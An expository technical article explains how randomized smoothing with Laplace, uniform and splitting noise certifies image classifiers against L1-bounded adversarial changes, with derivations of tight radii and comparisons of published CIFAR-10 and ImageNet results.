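# Certified L1 robustness from Laplace, uniform and splitting noise

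## How random noise yields a guarantee against L1 changes

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions provably survive small changes to the input. It runs an ordinary image classifier, usually a neural network, on many noisy copies of an image and returns the class predicted most often. The margin by which that class leads determines a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. The type of noise affects which measure of distance suits the guarantee. Gaussian noise, the most familiar type, suits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. For the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, researchers have developed guarantees using Laplace noise, uniform noise, and splitting noise, which cuts each pixel's range at a random point.

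Adversarial examples are inputs changed in ways that look like nothing to a person but make a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces their study to two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, that found the weakness independently. Adversarial changes take little compute to find, but random changes of the same small size almost never cause errors, so testing a classifier on randomly corrupted images reveals little about this weakness. Testing it against known attacks is better but doesn't prove that it will withstand a new one, and new attacks have broken many published defenses. For L1 changes, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that the standard attacks handled the limits on pixel values only approximately and so missed some of the changes an attacker could make. Tests with a corrected attack showed that earlier work had overestimated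 how robust its models were.

A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that the classifier's answer stays the same under every change up to a given size, including changes that no known attack would find. It does not prove that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate shows only that it stays wrong for nearby images.

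### What an L1 budget permits

Papers on L1 certificates usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Each pixel in a color image has three values, and each value counts as a separate coordinate. A 32-by-32 image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, therefore has 3,072 coordinates. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, so adjacent levels are 1/255 apart after scaling.

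With an L1 budget of 1, an attacker can change one coordinate from 0 to 1, move 255 coordinates by one step each, or do anything in between that adds up to the same total. Turning one black pixel white takes an L1 change of 3, since all three of its values change. Croce and Hein use a budget of 12 for attacks on CIFAR-10, which is enough to turn four black pixels white or to move nearly every coordinate in the image by one step. They describe L1 attacks as typically sparse, meaning that a few places change a lot and most of the image stays the same.

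A radius of 1 allows different changes in L2 than in L1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an L2 radius of 1 could change one pixel value by 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. An L1 radius of 1 also allows a single change of 255 steps, but only about 25 steps on each of ten values, or between two and three on each of a hundred. L2 squares each change, so small changes add little to the total, whereas in L1 every step adds the same amount. This is why the customary attack budgets differ so much, at 12 for L1 and 0.5 for L2, and why an L1 radius and an L2 radius cannot be compared by size alone.

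### From a vote to a proof

The base classifier f is an ordinary model that classifies noisy copies of the input. At an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f returns most often when random noise is added to x, and p is the probability that f returns that class under the noise. The certified radius at x is a distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably does not change.

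The proof holds for any model f, however it was trained. But a network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, which makes p low and the certificate small or absent. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with the same noise added. The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against, and they suggest thinking of it as drowning those changes out.

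*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains the guarantee by the overlap between the distributions of noisy inputs. If x and an altered input x′ are close together, their noisy copies have similar distributions. The base classifier receives only the noisy copy, so its answer cannot depend on which input the copy came from. The vote at x′ therefore cannot differ much from the vote at x.

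To calculate how much the probabilities can change, we consider the worst base classifier consistent with p, the only thing we know about it. The classifier divides the space of all possible noisy images into a part assigned to the winning class and a part assigned to the other classes. Under noise centered on x, the second part has total probability 1 − p. When the attacker shifts the input by v, the noise shifts with it, and the same part of the space has a new probability. We need to find how large that probability can be.

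The answer comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about telling two distributions apart. Rank every noisy image by the ratio of its likelihood after the shift to its likelihood before. In the worst case the other classes own the images with the highest ratios, taken in order until their total probability before the shift reaches 1 − p. No other arrangement lets them gain more. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, set this out as a greedy procedure that works for many kinds of noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, call the result the growth function. Write G(a, v) for the largest probability that a set can have after a shift v, if its probability before the shift was a. The answer is safe from every change of L1 size up to r if

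max G(1 − p, v) < 1/2, taken over all shifts v whose L1 norm is at most r.

If the other classes together have less than half the vote, the original class has more than half and must win. The certified radius is the distance up to which this condition holds.

As a toy example, suppose the input is a single whole number and the noise adds −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The winning class has probability p = 0.9 at input 0, and an attacker changes the input to 1.

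| Noisy value | Probability from input 0 | Probability from input 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | infinite |

The other classes have a total probability of 0.1 at input 0. In the worst case, the classifier assigns them the value 3, which the noise never produces from input 0, and the value 2, which it produces with probability 0.1. After the input moves to 1, these two values have a combined probability of 0.3, which is below one half, so the winner is safe. If the attacker moves the input to 2 instead, the other classes can also have the value 4, which the noise never produces from input 0 either. The values 3 and 4 then have a combined probability of 0.3 and the value 2 has 0.4, for a total of 0.7. The guarantee therefore covers a move of one but not a move of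 two. At p = 0.8 it would not cover even a move of one, since the other classes could then reach exactly one half.

A real image can be shifted in any of thousands of directions, and the set of images with high ratios can have a complicated shape. Most of the work of deriving a certificate for a new type of noise is finding the worst direction and measuring that set.

### The Gaussian case

For Gaussian noise the geometry is simple. The likelihood ratio rises steadily in the direction of the shift, so the worst-case region for the other classes is everything on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The worst base classifier is thus a linear one. Cohen and colleagues show that after a shift v it still returns the winning class with probability

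Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖₂/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on one coordinate, ‖v‖₂ is the L2 norm of the shift, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, with inverse Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half exactly when ‖v‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified L2 radius. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a p of 0.99 gives 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this certificate is tight, meaning that no larger one holds for every base classifier if only p is known. The linear classifier just described has the same p and changes its answer under any longer shift. Earlier guarantees were smaller than they could have been, starting with the one that Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) derived from privacy theory in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. A tight certificate can still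 understate a particular network's robustness, because that network is unlikely to be the worst one possible.

Gaussian noise certifies an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). It also certifies the same radius in L1, because the L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 norm. Noise designed for L1 is worth using only if it certifies a larger L1 radius.

### Two conditions on the vote

Requiring the winner to keep more than half of the vote is stricter than necessary when there are many classes. Suppose that the winner has 45 percent and the strongest rival 10 percent. A small change would not threaten the winner, but the one-half rule certifies nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove a fuller Gaussian formula that also uses the rival's share, and it would give a radius of 0.58σ in this case. Lee and colleagues explain why this formula is mostly not used in practice. With a neural network, one can only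 estimate these probabilities, and it is statistically harder to get a valid bound on every rival class than on one winner. Most implementations instead assume that a single rival could hold all of the remaining 1 − p, which is exact when there are only two classes.

The vote must also count every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure and report the winner's share of the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting this share into the usual Gaussian formula can produce a false certificate. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and one class takes nine-tenths of the rest, the reported share is 0.9, but the proof requires the probability that a copy is both kept and assigned to that class, which is only 0.09. In their one-dimensional example, the formula gives a radius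 of 0.19 at a point where the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. The certificate fails because the share of copies kept also varies as the input moves. They repair it by counting discarded copies in the total, which doesn't change the classifier's answers.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network under these continuous types of noise, so the usual procedure estimates it in two stages. In the version by Cohen and colleagues, the first stage draws 100 noisy copies and picks the class the network predicts most often. The second draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above one half, it replaces p in the radius formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

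Suppose that 95,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the chosen class. If we allow a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound on p is about 0.948. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.81, slightly less than the 0.82 we could certify if we knew p was 0.95.

The second stage uses fresh copies because choosing a class that did well in a sample, and then using the same sample to bound its probability, would bias the bound upward. Khilji and colleagues note that a single batch can also work if one computes valid bounds for every class before choosing among them.

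The failure probability of 0.001 means that, for any one image, there is at most a 0.1 percent chance that the randomly sampled copies lead the procedure to return a radius that is too large. When the bound on p is correct, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, however strong the attacker. But it applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes its vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system must estimate that vote from samples. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker working close to the certified radius can bring the vote near a tie and make the system abstain often, even though the ideal classifier's answer has not changed.

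Researchers evaluate a smoothed classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Images on which the procedure abstains count as failures. Levine and Feizi observe that, because of the one-half rule, certified accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy even at radii close to zero.

### Comparing noise at equal strength

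Wider noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the image and so tends to lower p. Types of noise therefore have to be compared at the same strength for the comparison to be fair. Yang and colleagues do this by matching σ, the standard deviation on one coordinate, which determines the scale parameters of the other distributions.

Laplace noise has a density that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, at a rate set by its scale b. Its variance is 2b², so b = σ/√2, where σ is the standard deviation. Uniform noise is equally likely to take any value between −λ and λ. Its variance is λ²/3, so λ = √3σ.

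| Noise level σ | Laplace scale b | Uniform half-width λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| 3.5 | 2.47 | 6.06 |

Levine and Feizi use the setting in the last row, where the noise can shift a pixel value by six times the full range of pixel values. Splitting noise replaces a pixel's value instead of adding to it, so its σ is not the standard deviation of added noise. Levine and Feizi keep the parameter λ for splitting noise because each noisy pixel value corresponds closely to one under uniform noise, and they report λ/√3 as its σ.

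## Laplace noise: from differential privacy to the tight certificate

The earliest of these certificates came from research on differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about anyone in it. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the status of the last. If the hospital adds random noise to the count, any published figure is almost as likely whether or not that patient has the disease, so the figure reveals little about that patient.

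The formal definition compares two databases d and d′ that are at most a distance of 1 apart. Usually the distance is the number of records that differ. A randomized algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make an outcome at most 10.5 percent more likely. A positive δ allows a small additional change in probability, which is necessary for some types of noise but not for Laplace noise.

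*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* introduced PixelDP, a defense that treats an image as the database and its pixel values as the records. It measures the distance between two images by a norm of their difference, such as the L1 norm. If a trained classifier satisfies differential privacy under this distance, a small change to the pixels can have only a limited effect on its output probabilities. PixelDP uses this guarantee for robustness and keeps nothing private, unlike most work on private machine learning, which limits what a model reveals about its training data.

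The approach works for large networks because any calculation on the output of a differentially private algorithm is just as private, provided that it does not use the original data again. It is therefore enough to add noise at one point in the network, and the guarantee holds however complicated the later layers are.

### The noise layer

Laplace noise suits the L1 norm because its density falls off exponentially. With scale b, moving one coordinate of the input by a distance s changes the likelihood of any noisy value by a factor of at most e^(s/b). When several coordinates move, these factors multiply, so the distances in the exponents add up to the L1 norm of the change. An L1 change of size r therefore gives ε = r/b with δ = 0.

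This holds when the noise is added directly to the image. PixelDP can also add it after one or more layers of the network, but those layers may enlarge the attacker's change before the noise is added. The sensitivity Δ is the largest factor by which they can enlarge it. For L1 changes and a linear layer, Δ is the largest L1 norm of any column of the weight matrix, because each column holds the effects of one input coordinate on all the outputs. To protect against L1 changes of size L, PixelDP uses Laplace noise with standard deviation √2ΔL/ε, or scale b = ΔL/ε. The paper's later formula for the largest certifiable change omits the √2, so applying it to a standard deviation would give a radius 41 percent too large.

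Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early in the network. Multiplying the sensitivities of individual layers gives an upper bound on their combined sensitivity, but this bound becomes looser as layers are added. No connection may bypass the noise layer, because it would give later layers access to the original data.

If the layers before the noise are unconstrained, training enlarges their weights until the signal overwhelms the noise and the guarantee fails. For L1 protection, PixelDP prevents this by rescaling the columns of the weight matrix to keep the sensitivity at 1. Training without the noise does not solve the problem, because certified accuracy then falls close to zero.

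### The robustness condition and PixelDP's experiments

PixelDP averages each class's score over the noise and returns the class with the highest average. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the privacy guarantee limits their averages in the same way as it limits probabilities. Write E_k for the average score of the winning class k and E_i for that of another class i. The winner stays the same under every change of the protected size if

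E_k > e^(2ε) · max E_i + (1 + e^ε)δ, with the maximum taken over all other classes.

With δ = 0, the top class's average must be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, because the top class's average could fall by a factor of e^ε and the runner-up's could rise by the same factor.

The scores can be the network's class probabilities or votes, which give 1 to the top class and 0 to the rest. Averaging the votes gives p. On CIFAR-10, votes produced higher certified accuracy than probabilities, partly because they push the averages further apart and allow tighter confidence bounds. Votes did slightly worse against actual attacks.

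Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, they put the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of Google's existing Inception-v3 classifier rather than retrain the whole classifier. They then trained the combination for another 20,000 steps. Certifying a prediction typically took about 300 noisy runs and 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single run.

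Most of these experiments used Gaussian noise and L2 changes. In networks built to withstand L2 changes of 0.1, ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5 to 68.3 percent on ImageNet and from 95.5 to 87.0 percent on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet network had a certified accuracy of 59 percent for L2 changes smaller than 0.09. No earlier defense had certified a network of that size on ImageNet.

The only L1 results with Laplace noise come from one comparison on CIFAR-10, with the noise after the first layer. In networks built for changes of 0.1, Laplace noise did better than Gaussian noise:

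| L1 results on CIFAR-10 | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Largest certified L1 radius | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.19 | 73% | 65.4% |

In networks built for changes of 0.3, Gaussian noise was ahead by 1.5 percentage points. These figures are weak evidence about which noise is better for L1, because both certificates were smaller than they could have been. The radii are also small. A change of 0.22 is a total of 56 brightness steps, spread over the image's 3,072 values.

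### The radius that follows from privacy

To turn the privacy condition into a radius, suppose that Laplace noise of scale b goes directly onto the image and that the scores are votes. The winner has an average of p, and its strongest rival has at most 1 − p. An L1 change of size r gives ε = r/b, so the winner is safe if

p > e^(2r/b) · (1 − p).

Solving for r gives a certified radius of

(b/2) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

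With b = 1, the radius is 1.10 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.99.

This is less than the privacy guarantee can support. For p = 0.9 and a change of size 1.10, where e^ε is 3, the argument allows for the winner's share falling from 0.9 to 0.3 while the other classes rise from 0.1 to 0.3. But those shares add up to only 0.6, and they must add up to 1. Since the other classes can at most triple their share to 0.3, the winner must still have at least 0.7. The others would have to grow fivefold to reach one half, which takes a change of ln 5, or 1.61.

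Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, derived a bound that avoids this loss. They measured the difference between two distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence of order α, defined as

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. As α increases, the outcomes with the highest ratio of P to Q dominate the average. In the limit, the divergence is the logarithm of the highest ratio. For Laplace noise centered on two different inputs, this limit is the L1 distance between the inputs divided by b.

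They then calculated how far the class probabilities must diverge before a different class can win. If p₂ is the runner-up's probability, the answer in the same limit is −ln(1 − p + p₂). The classifier sees only the noisy image, so its class probabilities cannot diverge more than the noise distributions do. The certified radius is therefore

−b · ln(1 − p + p₂).

If the runner-up could have all the probability that the winner does not, then p₂ = 1 − p and the formula becomes −b · ln(2(1 − p)). For p = 0.9 and b = 1 this gives ln 5 ≈ 1.61, the same value we got from the fivefold growth above.

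If only p is known, no larger radius can be certified. Li and colleagues credit the proof for two classes to Jiaye Teng, Guang-He Lee and Yang Yuan, who studied Laplace noise in *ℓ₁ Adversarial Robustness Certificates* (2019). For Gaussian noise and L2 changes, the Rényi method gave a smaller bound than the one Cohen and colleagues later found. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on that case and reported none for L1. They also brought stability training to this field. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss when the model's outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image differ, which tends to raise p.

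### Deriving the tight certificate

The Neyman-Pearson argument shows why the bound is tight. Suppose an attacker spends the whole budget r on one coordinate, moving its value from 0 to r. Laplace noise has density (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b), so the likelihood of a noisy value z changes by a factor of e^((|z| − |z − r|)/b). This factor depends on where z lies:

| Noisy value z | Likelihood after the shift divided by likelihood before |
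|---|---|
| Below 0 | e^(−r/b) |
| Between 0 and r | e^((2z − r)/b), rising from e^(−r/b) to e^(r/b) |
| Above r | e^(r/b) |

The ratio never exceeds e^(r/b), and it has this value everywhere above r. In the worst case, the other classes own noisy values in this region. Before the shift, the region has a total probability of ½e^(−r/b). If 1 − p is no larger than that, the other classes' entire share fits inside it, and the shift multiplies that share by e^(r/b). They reach one half when

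(1 − p) · e^(r/b) = 1/2.

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = −b · ln(2(1 − p)).

An attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget over several coordinates. Any change of L1 size r raises the likelihood of a noisy image by a factor of at most e^(r/b), so the other classes' share is at most (1 − p) · e^(r/b).

One of the worst possible base classifiers uses a single coordinate and returns another class whenever the noisy value is above a threshold t. To match the known p, t must be set so that the noise exceeds it with probability 1 − p. For p = 0.9 and b = 1, t is 1.61. If an attacker moves the input to t, the noisy value is above the threshold half the time and the vote is tied. Any larger move changes the answer, so the radius is the distance from the original center of the noise to the threshold.

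Yang and colleagues prove that this rule also holds for other noise. If the noise on each coordinate is independent and has a symmetric, log-concave density, the tight L1 radius is the value that the noise on one coordinate stays below with probability p. This covers Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise.

Their method also gives a quick derivation of the Laplace formula. They calculate how fast the other classes' share, q, can grow as the input moves. Under Laplace noise, the rate is at most q/b per unit of distance, so q grows at most exponentially. Growing from 1 − p to one half therefore takes a distance of at least b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))), which is the same radius.

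Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive the same result by solving an optimization problem for the worst base classifier. The solution also gives a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote. Within the certified radius, the winner keeps at least 1 − e^(r/b) · (1 − p) after a change of size r. With p = 0.9 and b = 1, a change of size 1 leaves the winner at least 73 percent of the vote. The privacy argument guarantees only 33 percent, because it divides 0.9 by e and ignores the limit on how much the other classes' share can grow.

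### How much the tight bound gains

The table compares the two radii for b = 1.

| p | Radius from the privacy condition | Tight radius | Tight radius divided by privacy radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 6.21 | 1.80 |

When the vote is nearly tied, the privacy argument gives almost the same radius as the tight certificate. As p approaches 1, its radius approaches half the tight one. When p is close to 1, the winner's share has to fall by a factor of only about two to reach a tie, while the other classes' share must grow many times over. The privacy argument allows both to change by the same factor, so it reaches a tie after about half the distance.

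The gain also affects whether Laplace noise gives a larger L1 radius than Gaussian noise, whose radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). At equal σ and p = 0.99, the Gaussian radius is 2.33σ, while the Laplace radius is 2.77σ with the tight certificate and only 1.62σ with the privacy argument. The tight Laplace radius is larger than the Gaussian one only when p is above about 0.95. At p = 0.9, it is 1.14σ, compared with 1.28σ for Gaussian noise. Laplace noise therefore helps most on images that the base classifier recognizes reliably under noise.

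### Using the runner-up's share

With a separate bound on the runner-up's probability p₂, the privacy condition gives a radius of (b/2) · ln(p/p₂), and the Rényi argument gives −b · ln(1 − p + p₂). Both radii are valid, so a certificate can use the larger one. With b = 1, p = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.02, they are 1.90 and 2.12, compared with 1.61 when only p is known. In the earlier example of a winner with 45 percent and a rival with 10 percent, the privacy condition gives 0.75 and the Rényi argument gives 0.43.

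The Rényi bound is not generally tight with more than two classes. It assumes that every losing class grows by the same factor, including classes that cannot win. We can do better by finding the smallest share the winner could have after a shift and the largest share the runner-up could have, and then finding the distance at which they meet. When p is above one half, that distance is

(b/2) · ln(1/(4(1 − p)p₂)).

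For p = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.02, the formula gives a radius of 2.41. At that distance, the winner and runner-up could each have 22 percent of the vote, and other classes the rest. If p₂ = 1 − p, the formula reduces to the tight radius for two classes.

### Changing the spread of Laplace noise

Once a certificate is tight, a larger radius requires a higher p or different noise, and Zhang and colleagues changed the noise. In thousands of dimensions, the L1 norm of Laplace noise hardly varies. For a CIFAR-10 image and b = 1, it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 55, so nearly every noisy copy is about equally far from the original image and almost none are close to it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a poor compromise because copies nearer the original are easier to classify.

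Lowering b brings the copies closer, but it also shrinks the variation in their distance, which reduces the overlap between the noise around the original image and the noise around an altered one. They therefore added a second parameter, k, and made the density of a noise vector z proportional to

‖z‖₁^(−k) · e^(−‖z‖₁/b).

Setting k = 0 gives ordinary Laplace noise. A larger k makes small noise vectors more likely. The average L1 norm is proportional to the number of coordinates minus k, while the norm's standard deviation is proportional to the square root of that difference and so falls more slowly as k grows.

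In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised b so that the new noise had the same average L1 norm as the Laplace noise used in training, but the norm varied more around that average. For example, a k of 500 on CIFAR-10 would require a b about 19 percent larger and would increase the standard deviation of the norm by about 9 percent.

The new noise has no simple formula for the radius. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst change still puts the whole budget on one coordinate, so each radius requires checking only one shift. They estimated p and the overlap between the original and shifted noise, using 100,000 random samples for the overlap, and allowed for the error in both estimates.

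They tested the method on networks that Teng, Lee and Yuan had already trained, so the comparison changes only the noise at prediction time and the certificate. For each radius, they reported the best certified accuracy among the available networks. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| L1 radius | Laplace noise | New noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 41% |
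| 1.0 | 30% | 34% |
| 1.25 | 23% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 22% |
| 1.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 14% | 17% |
| 2.25 | 12% | 14% |

The gains range from one to four percentage points. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 50 to 51 percent at radius 0.5, from 33 to 36 percent at 1.5 and from 15 to 16 percent at 3.5.

The improvement is consistent but small compared with the effect of training. Yang and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary Laplace noise and reached a certified accuracy of 61 percent at radius 0.5, ten percentage points more than Zhang and colleagues achieved with the new noise. Like Laplace noise, the new family makes all noise vectors with the same L1 norm equally likely. Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of distributions with this feature, and uniform noise, which lacks it, gave considerably higher certified accuracy.

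## Uniform noise: a simpler certificate and a larger radius

Adding independent uniform noise to each coordinate spreads the noisy copies of an image x evenly over a cube centered at x with sides of length 2λ. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cube has 3,072 dimensions. Because the density is constant inside the cube and zero outside it, deriving the certificate only requires comparing volumes.

### The overlap of two cubes

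Suppose the input has a single coordinate, λ = 1, and an attacker moves the value from 0 to 0.4. The noisy value lies between −1 and 1 before the move and between −0.6 and 1.4 after it. These ranges overlap from −0.6 to 1, which is 80 percent of each range. A noisy value in the overlap is as likely after the move as before, and the base classifier gives it the same answer because it receives only the noisy value. The move can therefore change at most 20 percent of the votes.

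Now let the attacker change every coordinate, the i-th by δᵢ. If no single change exceeds 2λ, the cubes around the original and the altered image overlap in a box whose side along coordinate i is 2λ − |δᵢ|. Dividing the volume of the box by the volume of a cube gives the share of noisy copies that fall inside the overlap. The rest, which we can call the lost share, is

1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/2λ).

Each factor in the product is the probability that one coordinate of the noisy copy stays within the overlap. The lost share is therefore the probability that at least one coordinate falls outside it, and this can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

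1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/2λ) ≤ Σ|δᵢ|/2λ = ‖δ‖₁/2λ.

Levine and Feizi prove the inequality one coordinate at a time. Multiplying a product that is at most 1 by another factor of 1 − |δᵢ|/2λ lowers it by at most |δᵢ|/2λ, so the full product is below 1 by at most the sum of the |δᵢ|/2λ.

The last step goes from volumes to votes. Write s for the lost share. A class's share of the vote at the original image has two parts: the votes it wins inside the box, and the votes it wins in the rest of the first cube. At the altered image, the first part is the same and only the second can differ. The second part has a total weight of s in both cases, so the class can gain or lose at most s. For every class k and any two images x and x′, its share of the vote p_k therefore satisfies

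|p_k(x) − p_k(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₁/2λ.

Each class's vote share is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the L1 norm, meaning that it changes by at most 1/(2λ) times the L1 distance the input moves. If the input moves 2λ or more, this bound holds trivially, since no share can change by more than 1.

### From vote shares to a radius

The winner starts with p and loses at most r/2λ under a change of L1 size r. It keeps more than half the vote as long as r is less than

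2λ(p − ½).

With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8.

If we also know the runner-up's probability p₂, we can use the gap between the two classes. The winner can lose r/2λ and the runner-up can gain the same amount, so they can't draw level before the change reaches

λ(p − p₂).

The two formulas agree when the runner-up class has all of the remaining probability, 1 − p. Lee and colleagues proved the first in 2019. Levine and Feizi later published a proof of the Lipschitz form, which implies the second.

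In the earlier example of a winner with 45 percent and a rival with 10 percent, the gap gives a radius of 0.35λ, or 0.61σ. This is slightly more than the 0.58σ from Gaussian noise and the 0.53σ from the privacy condition for Laplace noise. When the winner is far ahead, knowing p₂ adds little to the uniform radius. With p = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.02, it rises from 0.80λ to 0.88λ, whereas the Laplace radius rises by half.

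The proof also works when the noise has a different half-width λᵢ on each coordinate. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses this version, which it credits to Eiras and colleagues, for models that return many outputs for a single input. The lost share is then at most Σ|δᵢ|/2λᵢ, and the answer is safe if

Σ|δᵢ|/λᵢ < p − p₂.

Changing a coordinate that has wide noise uses up less of the margin than making the same change where the noise is narrow.

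### A limit on the radius

Lee and colleagues also showed that the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on one coordinate. If the attacker moves two coordinates by δ₁ and δ₂, both positive, the overlap has an area in those two directions of

(2λ − δ₁)(2λ − δ₂) = 4λ² − 2λ(δ₁ + δ₂) + δ₁δ₂.

Putting the whole change on one coordinate removes the last term and shrinks the overlap. The lost share is then exactly r/(2λ). An attacker who has to spread the change across coordinates removes less of the overlap, and some later certificates use this.

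To find the worst base classifier, Lee and colleagues divided the space of noisy images into four regions: images that noise can produce from only the original image, from only the altered image, from both, or from neither. The worst classifier assigns the whole first region to the winning class and the whole second region to other classes. Its choice in the second region does not affect the winning class's probability at the original image, because the noise around that image never reaches the region.

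A classifier that thresholds a single coordinate shows that the radius is tight. Suppose λ = 1, the input is at 0, and the classifier returns another class whenever the noisy value is above 0.8. This happens one time in ten, so p is 0.9 and the certified radius is 0.8. If the input moves 0.8 toward the threshold, the noisy value exceeds the threshold half the time and the vote is tied.

Lee and colleagues presented this result as a "warm-up" for their main subject, certificates against attacks that change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. They called the uniform radius "inadequate" because it cannot exceed λ. Even if p is 1, we know only that the base classifier gives the right class throughout the cube. A move of more than λ along one coordinate puts over half of the noisy copies outside the cube, where the classifier could return anything. Gaussian and Laplace radii, by contrast,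 grow without limit as p approaches 1. Lee and colleagues did no experiments with uniform noise.

Yang and colleagues did them the following year, and uniform noise gave the best L1 results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The limit mattered less than Lee and colleagues expected because λ can be chosen. A radius of 4 is possible with any half-width above 4, provided that a network can still classify the noisy images. The widest noise that Yang and colleagues used had σ = 3.5, or λ = 6.06, at which a radius of 4 requires a p of only 0.83, compared with 0.96 at σ = 2.5.

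### The three radii at equal σ

The one-coordinate rule of Yang and colleagues gives the tight L1 radius for all three kinds of noise. For uniform noise, the value that the noise stays below with probability p is λ(2p − 1), the same radius as before. These are the radii for σ = 1:

| p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
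| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for p up to about 0.93, Gaussian noise between there and about 0.95, and Laplace noise above that. These thresholds are the same at every noise level because all three radii are proportional to σ. At σ = 1, a radius of 1 requires p to be 0.79 with uniform noise, 0.84 with Gaussian noise and 0.88 with Laplace noise.

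The order at the top of the table depends on the density of the noise at its center. When the vote is close, the radius is roughly (p − ½) divided by that density. If the density is lower, the worst-case classifier's threshold has to lie further from the center to cut off the same share of the noise. At σ = 1, the central density is 0.29 for uniform noise, 0.40 for Gaussian noise and 0.71 for Laplace noise. No distribution with the same σ has a lower peak than the uniform one, so no other noise covered by the rule can give a larger radius when the vote is nearly tied.

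Further down the table, the tails of the noise matter more. At p = 0.99, the radius is the value that the noise exceeds 1% of the time, and this value can't be large for uniform noise because it has no tail. Under Laplace noise, the other classes' share grows by at most a fixed factor for each unit the attacker moves, so the attacker must move far to raise a tiny share to one half. Under uniform noise, the share can grow by a fixed amount per unit, however small it starts.

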